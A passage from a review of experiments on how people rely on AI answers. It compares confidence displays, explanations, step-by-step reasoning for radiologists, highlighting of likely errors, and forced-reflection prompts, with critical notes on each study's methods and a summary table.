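| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighting the uncertain words raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. No display had a statistically significant effect on accuracy or on the time people took.

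Highlighting raised people's agreement with the model by about six points, whether its answers were right or wrong. Because half of the answers were wrong, the gain and loss in accuracy cancelled out. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, the same shifts would have raised accuracy by almost five points (0.9 × 5.9 − 0.1 × 5.6). That gain would have come from people trusting the model more, without getting any better at finding its errors.

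People who saw scores for each step did about 28% fewer web searches than people who saw no scores. They also clicked on fewer links, though the paper's figures conflict on how many fewer, and were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But people who saw the scores were no more accurate, so the scores were at best a substitute for checking. The extra checking by people without scores didn't noticeably improve their accuracy either, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

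The displays also looked different. The single score appeared as a bar, the steps appeared as a diagram of linked boxes, and the uncertain words had a red background. People may have been responding to the diagram, which resembles an argument, as much as to the scores in it.

Wording matters when a chatbot expresses doubt in a sentence. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Blanchard and colleagues report that in a study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the confidence of an LLM's explanations matched its internal confidence.

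Readers of a long answer also have to decide which doubtful passages to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks these passages, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people checked documents with both this tool and a plain confidence display, when they could do only a limited amount of checking. They worked more efficiently with the new tool and found the work less demanding. The sample is small and the researchers were testing their own design, but readers plausibly need to know what to do about a doubtful passage.

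### Explanations, sources and visible inconsistencies

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without explanations and sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, rate the responses more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did visible inconsistencies in the explanations. Blanchard and colleagues think that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

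Inconsistencies help because readers can see them without looking anything up, but some wrong answers contain none. Sources can also mislead, and they seem to have misled the doctors who gave up correct answers when a citation appeared to support a wrong one.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that the format of an explanation can matter a lot. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. Each of the others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

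| What the radiologists saw | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's accompanying explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Compared with a diagnosis alone, the reasoning led radiologists to follow more of the right diagnoses, but it didn't clearly stop them from following wrong ones. The table therefore only weakly supports Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors.

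GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% compared with 75%), which could account for much of the 7-point difference. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the model was right. It was no longer significant when they used only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, though this left fewer cases.

The list of five did the most harm, even though doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which may discourage doctors from thinking of anything else. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so they would have been more accurate on average if they had followed it more often, even though this would have meant accepting its errors.

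### Highlighting likely errors

A tool can also mark passages it has identified as doubtful. The consultancy Accenture and MIT tested this on professional researchers, according to *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Each participant had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, using drafts from ChatGPT and any other sources. Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, gives the number of participants as 140 in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*.

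One group saw the drafts without highlighting. A second saw likely errors highlighted in orange and a list of likely omissions in blue. A third also saw purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and other information sources.

Participants without highlighting missed more errors than those with it, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. If these are relative figures, highlighting cut missed errors by about a quarter in the first summary and a tenth in the second. Highlighting had a larger effect on omissions. Participants found 17% of them without highlighting, 54% with errors and omissions marked, and 48% with all three colours. Marking errors and omissions didn't significantly increase the time taken. Adding purple, the third colour, had no clear benefit, and participants who saw it took 43% and 61% longer on the two tasks than those without highlighting.

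The researchers also planted some unmarked errors. These should have shown whether people neglect text that a tool hasn't marked, but the article doesn't report separately how many of them participants caught. It's also unclear whether the totals for missed errors include them.

This matters because a real tool will miss some errors. People helped produce the highlighting in the experiment, and Accenture described the tool to participants as hypothetical. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume unmarked text has passed a check.

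Suppose a draft contains ten errors and a reader would catch four of them unaided. With a tool that highlights possible errors, the reader catches 90% of the marked errors but only 10% of the unmarked ones, because the unmarked text looks safe. If the tool marks six errors, the reader catches 5.8 on average (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4). If it marks only two, the reader catches 2.6, fewer than the four caught without the tool. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company needs to know how many errors its tool misses.

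The participants didn't seem to notice how much the highlighting had helped. All three groups answered nearly the same way when asked whether they were more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Gosline of MIT takes this as a sign of overconfidence. The final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's drafts, although participants were free to use as little of the text as they wanted.

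### Forced pauses

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes people think before they continue. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested several of these on people using AI to make decisions, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion or making them wait for it. These steps reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best.

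The steps may work less well for writing. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2025), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues had 34 people write customer-support answers based on a document, with an LLM's help. Forcing steps improved the answers overall but didn't significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Unlike someone who has to decide between their own answer and the AI's, a writer can keep both, which can leave an error in the document that the writer would not have made alone.

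Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that asked people to examine an AI's plan, the steps it proposes before writing a draft. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which also affected the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind the plan. A second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

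The group that looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest flawed plans, but it differed significantly only from the what-if group, which did worst. The abstract's statement that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is easy to misread, because this comparison didn't show a significant improvement over having no prompt.

A second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and the participants' characteristics, reversed the ranking of the four groups. The assumptions group now had the lowest accuracy, significantly below the group with no prompt. The results for the tasks also reversed, so that people appeared to do better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones. These reversals suggest that the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong feedback. If so, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions prompt. Until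 they clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

Participants thought the what-if prompt was more helpful, although it had the worst results. Along with the ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that a company shouldn't choose an aid by asking users which one they like.

### Comparing the aids

Few experiments measured how an aid affected wrong answers, right answers and time. In the table, the percentages in brackets are for people who didn't have the aid or, in the radiologists' case, for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

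| Aid | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Time | Professionals doing their own kind of work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General warning (Kıyak and colleagues) | No clear change in advice-taking | Not separated from wrong answers | No figure | No, medical students |
| Confidence displays (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Followed 52–57% (52%) | Followed 77–89% (83%) | No clear change | No |
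| Explanations (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues) | Followed more | Followed more | No figure | No |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | Followed 30% (25–31%) | Followed 91–94% (81–90%) | No figure | Yes, but on test cases |
| Likely errors and omissions highlighted (MIT Sloan Management Review) | Missed fewer errors and found 54% of omissions (17%) | No figure | No clear change | Yes |
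| The same, with likely correct text also highlighted (MIT Sloan Management Review) | Missed fewer errors and found 48% of omissions (17%) | No figure | 43–61% longer | Yes |
| Assumptions prompt (Ghosh and colleagues) | Unclear | Unclear | No figure | No |

None of these aids clearly made people both reject more wrong answers and accept more right ones, whereas payment with instant feedback did both in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. Highlighting likely errors and omissions has the best results for written work, but the report on the Accenture experiment doesn't include how often the highlighting led people to delete true statements. If a tool wrongly marks many sentences, users may delete useful facts or start to ignore the marks.

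Of the two experiments on professionals, the Accenture one was closer to normal work. The Accenture researchers wrote a familiar kind of document over several days and could consult other sources. The radiologists diagnosed patients from short descriptions and one or two images, without the records or colleagues they would have at a hospital. A firm could repeat the Accenture experiment with its own tool by giving staff a draft with known errors, some of which the tool misses, and counting how many errors the staff find.
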